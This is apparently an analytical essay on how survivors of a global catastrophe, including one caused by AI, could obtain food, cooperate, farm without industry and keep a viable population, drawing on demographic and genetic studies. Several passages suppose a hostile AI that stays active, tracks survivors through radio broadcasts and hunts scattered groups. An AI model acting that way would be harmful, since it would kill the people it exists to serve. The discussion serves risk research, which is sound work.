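Shelters usually stock enough food to last until the danger passes, but the occupants also need food until their first harvest. Suppose a Swiss shelter closes at the beginning of May with 4.5 months of food. People come out in mid-September with no food left and winter ahead. If it closes at the beginning of November, they come out in mid-March, in time to plant, but still have to find food until summer. Seeds and hand tools would be far less useful without enough food to last until the harvest.

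People who sheltered through a pandemic would have no immunity to the disease, which people outside might still carry. A newly contacted village in the Amazon faces the same danger, but people leaving a shelter would know about infection and might have drugs and masks. Coming out too late would also be risky, because food outside would be rotting and someone else might have taken the nearest good land.

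What survivors could do next would depend on their shelter. A submarine crew could repair pumps, electrical equipment and engines, and perhaps get a small workshop running. The crew would probably include few or no women and nobody who had farmed for a living. A government bunker would have radios and people used to giving orders, though it's unclear who would still obey them. The Swiss could do much more, because their shelters are close together and would hold people who had run farms, hospitals and power stations the month before.

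The quickest way for most small groups to become useful would be to find farmers. A village that had survived on its own would know how to grow food there but might need antibiotics, steel or somebody who could fix a well pump. Hanson's objection to modern equipment is strongest if the refuge holds the only survivors. Engineers and machine tools are worth much more if there are other people to trade with.

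### Wealthy families and chosen crews

Rich people's bunkers are typically small. Hubbard says that even very wealthy customers often spend no more than half a million dollars on one, which pays for eight or nine rooms, including two bedrooms. Many prefer a modest bunker at each of their homes to a single huge one, in case they are in another city when disaster strikes. This is a sensible way to stay alive, but it produces isolated households that couldn't found a population by themselves.

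A larger family compound would have men, women and children who already knew one another, which is an advantage over a submarine. But the owners' most valuable skills would probably have been in business, while the people who could treat a wound or mend a generator would be employees whose pay was now worthless. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* describes a group of billionaires wondering how to keep their guards loyal. They considered combination locks on the food, disciplinary collars and robot guards. When the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff advised them to start treating their guards as friends, they rolled their eyes. The BBC's reporter once met a billionaire's former bodyguard who said the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker. That's a single anecdote, and he may have been exaggerating, but the billionaires' worry is understandable.

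A refuge with a crew chosen for farming, medicine and engineering would avoid much of this. Its members could be of both sexes and the right ages, bring their families, and spend years practising on the land they would later depend on. They could find out which crops failed while they could still order more seed. But somebody would have to persuade them to give up a normal life for a disaster that might never come. If they worked in shifts instead, half of the trained people would be outside when the doors closed. Even a well-chosen crew of 100 could not make its own antibiotics or replace a failed computer chip.

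The chosen crew would be much more likely to bring in a second harvest, but people are paying for the families' bunkers. An owner could cheaply make up part of the difference by giving the staff's families a place, hiring a farmer and getting to know the neighbours. Rushkoff told Baxter that "successful prepping is a team sport". Hubbard describes a development closer to this near his Texas factory, where 86 new houses each have a bomb shelter. It would be the beginnings of a village if the residents knew how to farm.

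## Scattered survivors of cities and industrial countries

Most people in industrial countries have no protective shelter and have never grown enough food to live on. Those who survived an AI catastrophe would usually do so because of circumstances they hadn't planned. The same circumstances would affect who else was alive nearby and how much food there was to share.

### How they would survive

In a pandemic, some people would survive because they were immune and others because they were never exposed. If the disease killed 99% of people at random, a married survivor's spouse would have a 1% chance of being alive. A survivor's blood relatives might have somewhat better odds, because immunity can run in families. Survivors would come from every occupation, but most would be alone at first, living on the food left in the homes on their street.

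In a nuclear war, survival would depend more on location. Someone visiting a small town for work might live while the rest of their family died at home. Farming families would often survive together, on land they knew. But a farm in Iowa or northern France sells a few crops instead of feeding a household, and it probably runs on diesel, fertiliser and bought seed.

If power and supply networks failed, nearly all skilled workers would still be alive at first, but each would have very little food. In general, the more people a catastrophe kills, the longer leftover supplies last and the harder it is to find anyone with a particular skill.

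### The first weeks

Water would run short before food. Rodriguez notes that the power would fail within 4 to 24 hours in some places, and many city taps depend on electric pumps. Bottled water wouldn't last long unless few people survived. Rodriguez assumes that people could get a month's normal supply, about 43 billion bottles at a million a minute. That would be 11 bottles each for four billion survivors, or more than 50,000 each for 800,000.

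Most people would soon be drinking from rivers, lakes and rain barrels, and untreated sewage would be running into the rivers. Boiling the water kills germs but takes fuel. Dysentery and cholera spread easily in those conditions, especially in crowded camps. Someone alone in an empty city could choose a cleaner source and collect antibiotics from every pharmacy. Medicines generally expire within 1 to 10 years, though, and people who needed dialysis would die long before then.

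Survivors would have to learn to produce food before leftover supplies ran out. Rodriguez estimates that after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, these supplies would support the billions of survivors for only several months to a year. They would last up to a decade only if most of those survivors died early, leaving hundreds of millions of people or fewer.

Rodriguez calls this calculation very rough. It assumes that people eat all the stored food before it spoils, so the food could run out sooner than estimated. It also leaves out livestock and crops still in the fields, which could make the food last longer. According to a commenter on the post, the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats could provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food. Two hundred billion person-days would feed 4 billion people for 50 days, or 800 million people for about eight months.

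### When 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people die

Rodriguez uses three imagined catastrophes to judge whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation.

| | 50% dead | 90% dead | 99.99% dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Limited pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Alive at first | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None to infrastructure or climate | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change |
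| How long leftovers last | Up to a year for billions, up to a decade for far fewer | About a year to a decade or more | Several years to decades |
| Likely survivors later | Tens of millions, perhaps hundreds of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
| Extinction | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere in the first case, but assumes it does in order to have a baseline. Under that assumption, the number of survivors falls from 4 billion to between 10 and 100 million as they fight over supplies.

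The commenter who counted the livestock thinks this is far too pessimistic. Half as many people need half as much food, and they could keep the better half of the farms and power plants running. Agriculture makes up only about 5% of the world economy, so plenty of people would be free to retrain. Food production per survivor didn't break down after the Black Death. Another commenter replied that workers in critical industries might stay home for fear of infection, and that the military probably couldn't replace them.

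The first commenter makes a good case that the survivors would have enough land, equipment and labour, but it is less certain that they would use them in time. This scenario assumes that the power grid is undamaged. An AI that released a disease might also disable the grid, which would leave the survivors worse off.

In the second case, fallout would add to the hunger. Rodriguez cites a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The US and Russian arsenals now total roughly 2,500 megatons, which suggests lethal fallout on 7.5% of the hemisphere if the area scales with explosive power. Billions of people could still live in that area, because 95% of people live on a tenth of the land. The lethal area would shrink over the first year as the radiation faded. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors could also melt down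 if their pumps stopped working. But Rodriguez expects large areas, such as much of Australia, to escape serious contamination.

With 99.99% of people dead, even the scarcest food supplies would last the survivors at least 50 years if they didn't spoil. Rodriguez worries more about droughts, storms and outbreaks than about food running out, because they might reduce the population to tens of thousands. Groups might also avoid one another for fear of infection and stay too small to last, even though Rodriguez roughly estimates that their neighbours would be within walking distance.

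### Whether people would cooperate

Rodriguez expects a great deal of violence, but research on ordinary disasters suggests that people behave much better. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, a review of about 50 years of studies, reports that people in disasters don't panic or abandon important responsibilities. Looting is very rare after typical disasters in Western societies, though the evidence from elsewhere is less clear.

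Rumours of crime often spread further than crime itself. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (2024) describes a survey taken after tornadoes in Arkansas in 1952. In the affected areas, 58% of people had heard stories of looting, but only 9% thought looters might have taken something of theirs. In the areas hit by the 2011 Japanese tsunami, crime fell by 18.2% from the previous year, compared with 6.6% nationally.

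Looting was widespread on the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, after Hurricane Hugo destroyed more than 90% of homes and infrastructure. Researchers blame the scale of the destruction, ineffective officials, a corrupt police force, and crime and inequality that predated the storm. An AI catastrophe could cause similar destruction and helplessness in many places at once.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the disaster research. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* warns that most of the field studies come from the United States. People in ordinary disasters can also expect outside help, but Rodriguez points out that survivors of a global collapse could not.

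Studies of hunger are a closer comparison. Thomas, Paine and Brenton combine earlier reviews into three stages:

- **Exploration**: people share more than usual, call on distant contacts and try new ways of getting food. Riots are most likely now, while people still have the strength.
- **Retrenchment**: they hide their stocks and share only with close relatives. Theft and violence increase, and the old and poor drop out of the sharing.
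- **Exhaustion**: even families stop working together, and people hoard food from members of their own household, though some sharing often continues.

Trust can weaken well before the last stage. A London School of Economics blog quotes a farmer in central Tanzania who lived through a bad lean season after the 2005–2006 drought: "You cannot trust anyone with food when it is the time of hunger."

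However, a modern urban population can keep cooperating for some months. In the western Netherlands, official rations fell below 400 calories a day by the end of the winter of 1944–1945. About 20,000 of the 2.6 million people affected died. The toll stayed below 1% partly because households and local communities found ways to feed one another. But the region was liberated in May 1945, while survivors of a global collapse would have no one outside to rescue them.

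How well people cooperated would therefore depend a lot on how much food each person had. The survivors of a very deadly pandemic might stay generous while they learned to farm. After a network failure, a large city could go through all three stages within months.

Some shortages would be too severe for survivors to solve by sharing. Suppose 100 people have enough food for six months and their first harvest is a year away. If they share the food equally at full rations, they all run out six months before the harvest, though the same food could have fed 50 of them until then.

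Rodriguez expects violence to subside once the survivors have enough supplies, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Commenters replied that groups also fight for revenge, or because each fears the other will strike first. Two villages with plenty of food could therefore still go to war, and they might lose the farmers who were teaching everyone else.

### Finding land and learning to farm

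Hungry people would leave the cities after a network failure, but survivors of a pandemic that killed nearly everyone might travel into them to collect supplies. Rodriguez expects these survivors to meet in cities, along roads and at water sources.

*Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) used aerial images to measure the gardens, parks and sports fields of Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, which is close to the median size for the world's cities. Planting three-quarters of this ground with peas, the best crop for the purpose, would feed about 20% of residents. One person needs 292 square metres of peas, and the average house has about 150 square metres of usable ground. In a small city, though, farmland might be only a walk away.

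Feeding everyone else would take another 1,140 hectares of potatoes at the edge of the city, plus 110 hectares of canola to make biodiesel for the tractors. A city of 10 million people would need 1,560 square kilometres of potatoes, about the area of Greater London, based on Boyd and Wilson's figure of 156 square metres per person. That figure assumes industrial yields, so people without machines or fertiliser would need even more land.

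A high death toll would make land much easier to find. If 90% of the people in Palmerston North died, its gardens and parks could feed the remaining 9,180 twice over. But Boyd and Wilson assume the electricity and piped water still work. In dry weather, crops may need five litres per square metre a day, so one person's peas could take 1,460 litres a day, or 146 ten-litre buckets. Without pumps, survivors would do better beside a stream or in a place with reliable rain.

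Rodriguez guesses that 5–25% of survivors who had never farmed, hunted or foraged could meet their needs while they learned. They would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and plenty of books. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several expeditions that starved with food around them, and found almost all of it. But someone learning from a book has nobody to correct misunderstandings. A beginner who plants too early may not discover the mistake for weeks, and may have eaten the spare seed by then. One experienced grower could prevent many such mistakes, so it might be worth walking a long way to find one.

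### Farming without fuel, electricity or fertiliser

Many experienced farmers would have to relearn their work too. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to four major crops if electrical infrastructure failed worldwide. They compared yields around the world with local climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, pesticides and nitrogen, then fitted an equation of the form

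ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where each *x* is an input or a local condition and each *β* measures its effect. Because the equation uses a logarithm, losing an input cuts the yield by a percentage and not by a fixed number of tonnes. Going from full irrigation to none, for example, cuts maize yields by 40%.

In the first year, farmers would still have about 12% of their usual nitrogen fertiliser. They could also keep their machines running, because the world's stored diesel is equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Once the stocks ran out, they would have only animal power and the animals' manure. The average losses are:

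| Crop | First year | After stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yield losses reach 75% in parts of Central Europe but average about 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs. The first year would be critical, because world food reserves typically last four to seven months. Moersdorf and colleagues think farmers could use that year to build wagons and tools and learn new methods.

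If half of humanity died and yields halved, the harvest per survivor would be the same as before as long as people still planted all the land, but that would be hard. The model in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* includes one working animal for every five hectares, although modern cattle aren't bred to pull ploughs. The paper also assumes that people could make and distribute hand tools and animal-drawn tools, and warns that losses would be larger if they couldn't.

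The model also leaves out seed supply and farmers' knowledge. Most maize comes from hybrid seed that farmers buy, and seed saved from such crops may grow poorly. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, was an overall loss of 60%. The newer figures are more detailed but probably too optimistic, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge.

People could make up some of the loss by wasting less food and eating crops that now go to animals and biofuels, measures that *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* considers. Farmers could also switch to millet, sorghum and legumes, which cope better with few inputs, according to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Can a world at conflict still feed itself?* Earlier work cited in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured* found that feeding everyone without industry was technically feasible in normal sunlight. But the food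 would also have to reach people, and *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports after an infrastructure failure of this kind.

A nuclear winter would make all of this harder. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, modelled farmers growing winter wheat with working animals and no fertiliser. In the model, the farmers produce more than 8.3 billion tonnes over seven years, and the animals eat a quarter of it. Production eventually reaches 80% of the calories humanity needs, but the animals' share and the collapse of trade reduce what people can use to 30%.

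Food equal to 30 per cent of today's demand would feed about 2.4 billion people, three times as many as are alive at the start of Rodriguez's second case. But the food would be concentrated in some countries, and the survivors might be in others. Survivors would also have to keep their oxen alive through the first winters, when hungry families would be very tempted to eat them.

A fuel shortage would be less urgent if few people survived. If 800 million people farmed a tenth of today's land and the diesel stocks were intact, the fuel would last about 13 years at the current rate of use per hectare, though Rodriguez expects diesel to spoil after about ten. Tractors could give survivors time to breed and train draft animals, but they would eventually need the animals.

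### Bringing rare skills together

Scattered survivors would have a wider range of skills than remote villagers or a submarine crew, because they would come from the whole industrial workforce. They might include surgeons, toolmakers and turbine designers, but very few of them would be in the same place.

If a trade has 50,000 practitioners worldwide, about 50 would be left after 99.9% of people died at random, and about five after 99.99% died, perhaps two in China and one each in India, Poland and Brazil. In the second case, the chance that none survive is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so the trade would almost certainly still exist somewhere, but the people who needed it might never find out where.

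Jobs that need several rare trades would be affected much more. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and a repair needs one person from each of two trades with five practitioners left in each. Each of the 25 possible pairs has a 1 in 800 chance of being in the same group, so the chance that any group has both specialists is about 3%. If the repair needs three such trades, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

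Common occupations would have many more survivors. An occupation with 20 million members would still have about 2,000, or two or three per group. A typical group might therefore include someone who could set a broken leg but no one who could repair an X-ray machine.

Deaths in a real catastrophe wouldn't be random. People in a rare trade often work together in a few factories, so the catastrophe might spare or kill a whole team.

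Radio would be the quickest way to bring specialists together. Rodriguez quotes Dartnell's account of prisoners of war who made receivers from razor blades, safety pins and pencils. People with only receivers couldn't reply, but a settlement with one working transmitter could tell thousands of them which skills it needed and where to go. If a hostile AI was still active, it would also learn the settlement's location from the broadcast.

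The specialists would then need a reason to leave a group that was feeding them, and the new settlement would need enough spare food to support people who weren't farming. A turbine engineer who was 55 when the catastrophe struck might have 20 years left to find colleagues and train apprentices, and could easily spend the first five growing food.

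## How many people a surviving population needs

Survivors could have food, land and useful skills and still die out because there were too few of them. Published estimates of the minimum number range from about 100 to 44,000 people, largely because some cover a few generations and others cover centuries in complete isolation. All are estimates for keeping a population alive, which takes far fewer people than maintaining modern technology.

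### Why small populations die out

Inbreeding is the best-known danger to a small population. Most people inherit some harmful genes from one parent, but these do little damage because the other parent supplies a working copy. Relatives often carry the same harmful genes, so their children are more likely to inherit two bad copies. In a small, closed group everyone eventually becomes related, and avoiding marriage between cousins only delays the problem.

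Chance is a greater threat to the smallest groups. If boys and girls are equally likely, four children will all be the same sex one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). For ten children, the odds are about 1 in 500. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) modelled family lines that each begin with one woman. In the model, a line needs an average of about 2.7 children per woman to avoid almost certain extinction, even if no child dies young. At the usual replacement level of 2.1, only six of 100 simulated lines lasted, but those six kept growing.

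The risk of dying out by chance is therefore highest at the start, and a group with many couples is much safer than a single family. If 50 couples each had an independent 6% chance of founding a lasting line, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

People who live far apart may also struggle to find partners, or helpers for hunting and childcare. Biologists call this an Allee effect. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated small populations using birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers. Inbreeding alone threatened only populations that started with about 50 people. The Allee effect was much more dangerous, and a population of 1,000 died out in every run if a shortage of partners lengthened the average gap between births from three years to four, a gap well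 within the range for living hunter-gatherers.

Those simulated populations had little margin for error, because they grew by only about 0.8% a year even without a shortage of partners. Survivors who farmed successfully and lost fewer children could withstand longer gaps.

Local disasters are the other main threat. In 1885, Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with about a hundred inhabitants, lost 15 men when their boat sank. Such a loss would barely affect a large country, but it removed most of the island's working men. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of isolated villages that each began with 1,000 people. One village collapsed after a random catastrophe left too few people of suitable age and sex to form couples.

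These dangers make one another worse, in a cycle biologists call an extinction vortex. If a storm kills half a village, the survivors have fewer partners to choose from, their children are more inbred, and the smaller village is less able to survive the next storm.

### How quickly genetic variety disappears

Geneticists often measure variety as heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population are different. In a closed population that mates at random, it falls according to the formula

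H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2N))^t,

where H(0) is the variety at the start, H(t) is the variety after *t* generations, and *N* is the effective population size. The effective size is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose variety as fast as the real one. *N* people carry 2*N* copies of each gene, so two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2*N* chance of coming from the same original.

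A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its remaining genetic variety each generation. After ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, it has about 90% left (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). An effective size of 500 would leave about 99%, and even an effective size of 10 would leave about 60%.

The total loss of genetic variety depends on how long the population stays small. If an effective population of 50 doubled every generation, it would lose only about 2% of its variety in total, because the losses would shrink as it grew. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million people descended from some 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of Tay-Sachs disease and several other inherited conditions, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

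The effective size is usually well below the head count, because some people are too old to have children, some never have any, and others have many. An uneven sex ratio reduces it further. If *M* men and *F* women have children, and the population is otherwise ideal, its effective size is 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*). Fifty men and 50 women give 100, but 95 men and 5 women give only 19. A submarine crew of a hundred healthy young adults could therefore be a very poor founding population if nearly all of them were men.

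### The 50/500 rule and its revision

Conservation biologists have long used a 1980 rule of thumb based on work by Franklin and Soulé. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep its ability to adapt indefinitely. At around 500, new mutations should add genetic variation about as fast as chance removes it. The figure of 50 came from the opinions of animal breeders and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals.

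Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argue that both numbers should be doubled. They note, for example, that houseflies suffered from inbreeding after five generations at an effective size of about 90. They also suggest that the effective size of a wild population is typically 10–20% of its head count, which gives the following conversions:

| Effective size | Approximate head count | Purpose |
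|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250–500 | Limit inbreeding for about five generations (original rule) |
| 100 | 500–1,000 | Limit inbreeding for about five generations (revised) |
| 500 | 2,500–5,000 | Keep the ability to adapt indefinitely (original rule) |
| 1,000 | 5,000–10,000 | Keep the ability to adapt indefinitely (revised) |

The case for doubling the short-term figure may be weaker for people than for wild animals. Frankham and colleagues calculate that five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce an average wild population's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, by 26%. Their result matches the formula

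remaining fitness = e^(−*BF*/2),

where *F* is the share of genetic variety lost, here about 5%, and *B* measures how many harmful hidden genes each individual carries. They use a value of 12 for *B*. The human estimates that Vaesen and colleagues collected range from 0.58 to 3.2, and even the highest gives a loss of only about 8%. This probably understates the harm, because the human figures count deaths but not reduced fertility.

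Biologists still disagree about the revision. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a paper on otters, notes that some researchers consider 50 and 500 sufficient. *On the consequences of ignoring purging on genetic recommendations* (2015) objects that such rules neglect purging, in which natural selection removes harmful genes that inbreeding has exposed. Purging can make later generations healthier, but it happens because people who inherit those genes die young or have no children.

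A population can fall below the long-term threshold without being close to extinction. According to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, hardly any livestock breeds have an effective size above 1,000. But farmers protect their animals from hunger and predators, and nobody would protect the survivors in that way.

A minimum viable population has to be large enough to survive chance events and disasters, as well as to maintain genetic diversity. Frankham and colleagues suggest a standard of a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations, which would be about a thousand years for people. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* reports that estimates for 102 vertebrate populations average 7,316 adults. Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people is much lower because it covers only genetic diversity. Rodriguez treats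 droughts, storms and epidemics separately, so a group of 1,000 may have enough genetic diversity to found a large population and still be in serious danger from these events.

### Estimates for interstellar crews

Researchers who study travel to other stars have considered a similar problem. A crew on a voyage lasting centuries can't recruit anyone, and its descendants must be healthy enough to found a settlement on arrival. Hein and colleagues compare the main estimates of how many people such a crew would need.

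The anthropologist John Moore proposed a spacecraft crew of 80 to 150, based partly on how small bands of hunter-gatherers have lived. But people in such bands normally find partners in neighbouring bands, which a spacecraft wouldn't have. When the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated a crew of 150 over 200 years, inbreeding reached an unhealthy level and only about 50 people were left at the end.

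Using a later model, Marin and Beluffi (2018) found in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* that an even smaller crew of 98 could be enough for a much longer voyage, about 6,300 years. The simulated crew avoids inbreeding and follows rules about when to have children. Women average three children each until the ship nears capacity, and then births slow down. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit. According to Hein and colleagues, the model leaves out mutation and the random loss of genes.

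At the other extreme, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people. He wanted about 10,000 to arrive in good health even if a disaster struck on the way. His simulations suggested that around 2,000 people could last some centuries, but he didn't consider that safe enough.

A group of 98 survivors on Earth would need accurate family records and people willing to let the community decide when and with whom they had children. Strangers who had met in a ruined city might refuse to live that way. But survivors could move to another valley or join their neighbours, while Smith's travellers have nowhere to go if their ship is damaged. Hein and colleagues favour a middle course for a ship, with several villages of 500 to 1,000 people that could be kept apart during an epidemic. Survivors with enough land could copy this arrangement fairly easily.

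### What happened to real founders

In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. Violence killed most of the men, and by 1800 only one was alive, along with several women and many children. The population nevertheless grew to nearly 200 by 1856, when the islanders moved to Norfolk Island. *'Mutiny on the Bounty'* (Benton, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) reports an extreme imbalance in their descendants' ancestry, with European forefathers and Polynesian foremothers.

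The descendants had health problems but were far from dying out. *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* reports migraine in 25.7% of its Norfolk Island participants, compared with an estimated 12% among people of European descent elsewhere. On Tristan da Cunha, which seven founders populated in the nineteenth century, 36% of people have asthma. Elsewhere the rate rarely exceeds 10%, according to *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response*. More than one of the founders had asthma and passed it on to a population too small to dilute it.

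The first Māori settlers were a much larger group. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* estimates that about 517 people founded New Zealand's population around 1244, with a range of 435 to 582. The population grew by about 1% a year and reached roughly 120,000 by 1769. The estimate of the founding group comes from fitting a settlement model to archaeological and population records.

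Genetic evidence also suggests a large founding group. The variety in the first settlers' maternal DNA points to a planned mass migration, according to *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago*. But the genetic data are limited. *Leveraging known Pacific colonisation times to test models*, which tried to date the settlement from DNA, had only 22 samples from New Zealand and none from anywhere else within about 2,000 kilometres.

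Baum and colleagues' figure of about 70 founders for Polynesia and the Americas is a risky guide to how many survivors would be enough. *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005) estimated an *effective* founding population of fewer than 80 for the Americas. If the effective size was 10–20% of the head count, as in many wild species, an effective size of 80 would mean 400 to 800 people.

A population of a few thousand can last for centuries without growing. The Faroe Islands, in the North Atlantic, had a nearly constant population of about 4,000 from 1320 to 1820, according to *SNP heterozygosity, relatedness and inbreeding of whole genomes from the isolated population*. The islanders were fairly isolated but had some outside contact.

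Successful founders are easier to study than failed ones, which makes small groups look safer than they are. Polynesians once lived on Pitcairn, but only traces of them remained when the mutineers arrived. In the Brazilian Amazon, about 75% of Indigenous societies died out after European colonisation, according to *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*. The paper puts the minimum viable population there at around 100, but also describes links between Indigenous groups as essential. A village of 100 that exchanges marriage partners with its neighbours is much safer than an isolated one.

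### How far survivors would have to travel

Suppose ten villages each have an effective size of 50. If they never meet, each village loses 1% of its genetic variety per generation. If people regularly marry across all ten, the villages become more like one population of 500 and lose only 0.1%. Even occasional visitors could bring new partners, along with seed and warnings of disease.

Rodriguez roughly estimates how far groups of survivors would have to travel to meet one another if a catastrophe left 800,000 people alive. If they lived in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to meet another. Groups of 100 would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. The largest areas in the estimate are about the size of England or Wales.

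If the groups were spread evenly over the 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, bands of ten would be about 40 kilometres apart, groups of 100 about 130 kilometres apart, and groups of 1,000 about 410 kilometres apart. Someone who knew the way and walked 20 kilometres a day would reach the nearest group in about two days, a week and three weeks respectively.

Without directions, finding anyone could take years. Rodriguez's estimate assumes that people are looking for one another, and it doesn't account for mountains and oceans. Two groups on neighbouring islands might have no boat to reach each other. But people could light signal fires on hills, and some could drive until the petrol spoiled after about five years.

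Rodriguez considers it extremely unlikely that every group would remain too small to sustain itself after a catastrophe of this size. Fear of disease or violence might keep people apart for months or years, but this outcome would require thousands of groups to avoid contact for a generation. Rodriguez's conclusion seems right if the danger fades, but a hostile AI that remained active would give people a lasting reason to hide.

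### Why many groups are safer than one

In the general form of Rodriguez's toy calculation, if each of *n* independent groups has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that they all do is *p*ⁿ. For 800,000 survivors in 800 groups of 1,000, a 99% risk per group again gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. If the same number of people live in 80 groups of 10,000, with the same risk per group, the chance of extinction rises to 45%.

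This comparison isn't a reason for people to stay in small groups, because it gives a group of 10,000 the same chance of dying out as a group of 1,000, although the larger one should be much safer. Rodriguez would put the risk for a group of 10,000 at 90% at most. With 80 such groups at that risk, the chance of extinction falls from 45% to about 1 in 5,000.

Even if some groups survived, the remaining people could be few and scattered. If there were 800 groups, each with a 99% risk of dying out, eight would survive on average. If each surviving group still had 1,000 people, the total population would have fallen from 800,000 to 8,000, and the groups might be on different continents.

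The formula helps explain why Rodriguez's turning point for extinction, between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, is far above the 100 to 1,000 people needed for genetic diversity. Suppose the survivors live in groups of 1,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, it takes 69 groups, or 69,000 people, to bring the chance of extinction down to 50%. If each has a 90% chance, seven groups are enough. Rodriguez's range therefore roughly matches a belief that between 90% and 99% of groups this size would fail. Someone who thought half of them would survive would need far fewer people to be optimistic.

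### When one cause can destroy every group

The formula can also allow for correlated failure. Let *c* be the probability of a single cause that destroys every group. If it doesn't occur, the groups still face their separate dangers, so the total chance of extinction is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 99%, the results are:

| Chance of a cause that destroys every group | 80 groups | 800 groups |
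|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 45% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 50% | 10.03% |
| 50% | 72% | 50.02% |

With 800 groups, even a 1% chance of a shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk that every group dies. A shared cause could be an AI that can find and kill every group, or one whose factories make the whole planet uninhabitable. Increasing the number of groups to 8,000 would make the chance that they all die independently (*p*ⁿ) negligible, but it wouldn't change the chance of a shared cause (*c*).

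A shared danger can undermine the calculation even if it doesn't kill everyone directly. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect all the groups, though not equally. For example, if the winter is equally likely to be mild or severe, and each of 800 groups has a 90% chance of dying out in a mild one and a 99.9% chance in a severe one, the average risk per group is about 95%. At that risk, extinction would be practically impossible if the groups were independent. But in a severe winter they would all face the higher risk together, so the chance of extinction is about 22% (half of 0.999⁸⁰⁰).

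Groups that live near each other can also face the same disasters. If only part of Australia remained habitable, for instance, one drought or epidemic could reach all the survivors. Counting the groups would then be almost meaningless, though Rodriguez considers such a concentration very unlikely.

Survival also depends on how long the threat lasts. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in control would have no deadline. If the AI had a constant 1% chance each year of finding and killing everyone, its chance of doing so within a century would be 63%. If its power stations failed after the first year, leaving it no further chance, the total would stay at 1%. Shutting down the AI could therefore do more for human survival than founding hundreds of extra villages.

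The colonisation of the Amazon threatened many separate societies and, over centuries, destroyed about three-quarters of them, far more than independent bad luck would explain. The survivors included some in places that outsiders seldom reached. An AI might search more thoroughly than colonists did, but groups that differed in location, food supply and ways of hiding would be harder to destroy by any single method.

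Contact between groups would make this kind of separation harder to maintain. A traveller looking for a marriage partner could carry an infection from village to village, or leave a trail for an AI to follow. Small groups might have to accept these risks, since a band of ten would probably die out without outsiders. A village of 5,000 could wait to make contact until it knew whether the AI was still running.

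## How population size and skills limit the technology survivors keep

A closed community of 1,000 people may have enough genetic variety to last for centuries and still be too small to keep the technology it started with. Children inherit genes automatically, but somebody has to teach them how to make a fishing net or harden steel, and most learners end up worse than their teacher. Cumulative culture is anthropologists' term for knowledge built up over generations that no individual could work out alone. If a community loses part of it, even healthy and clever descendants may be unable to recover it.

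### Henrich's model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed the best-known explanation of how population size affects skill. He imagines a community in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best net maker. Most learners make worse nets than the expert because they misunderstand or forget some of what they see. A few make better ones, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

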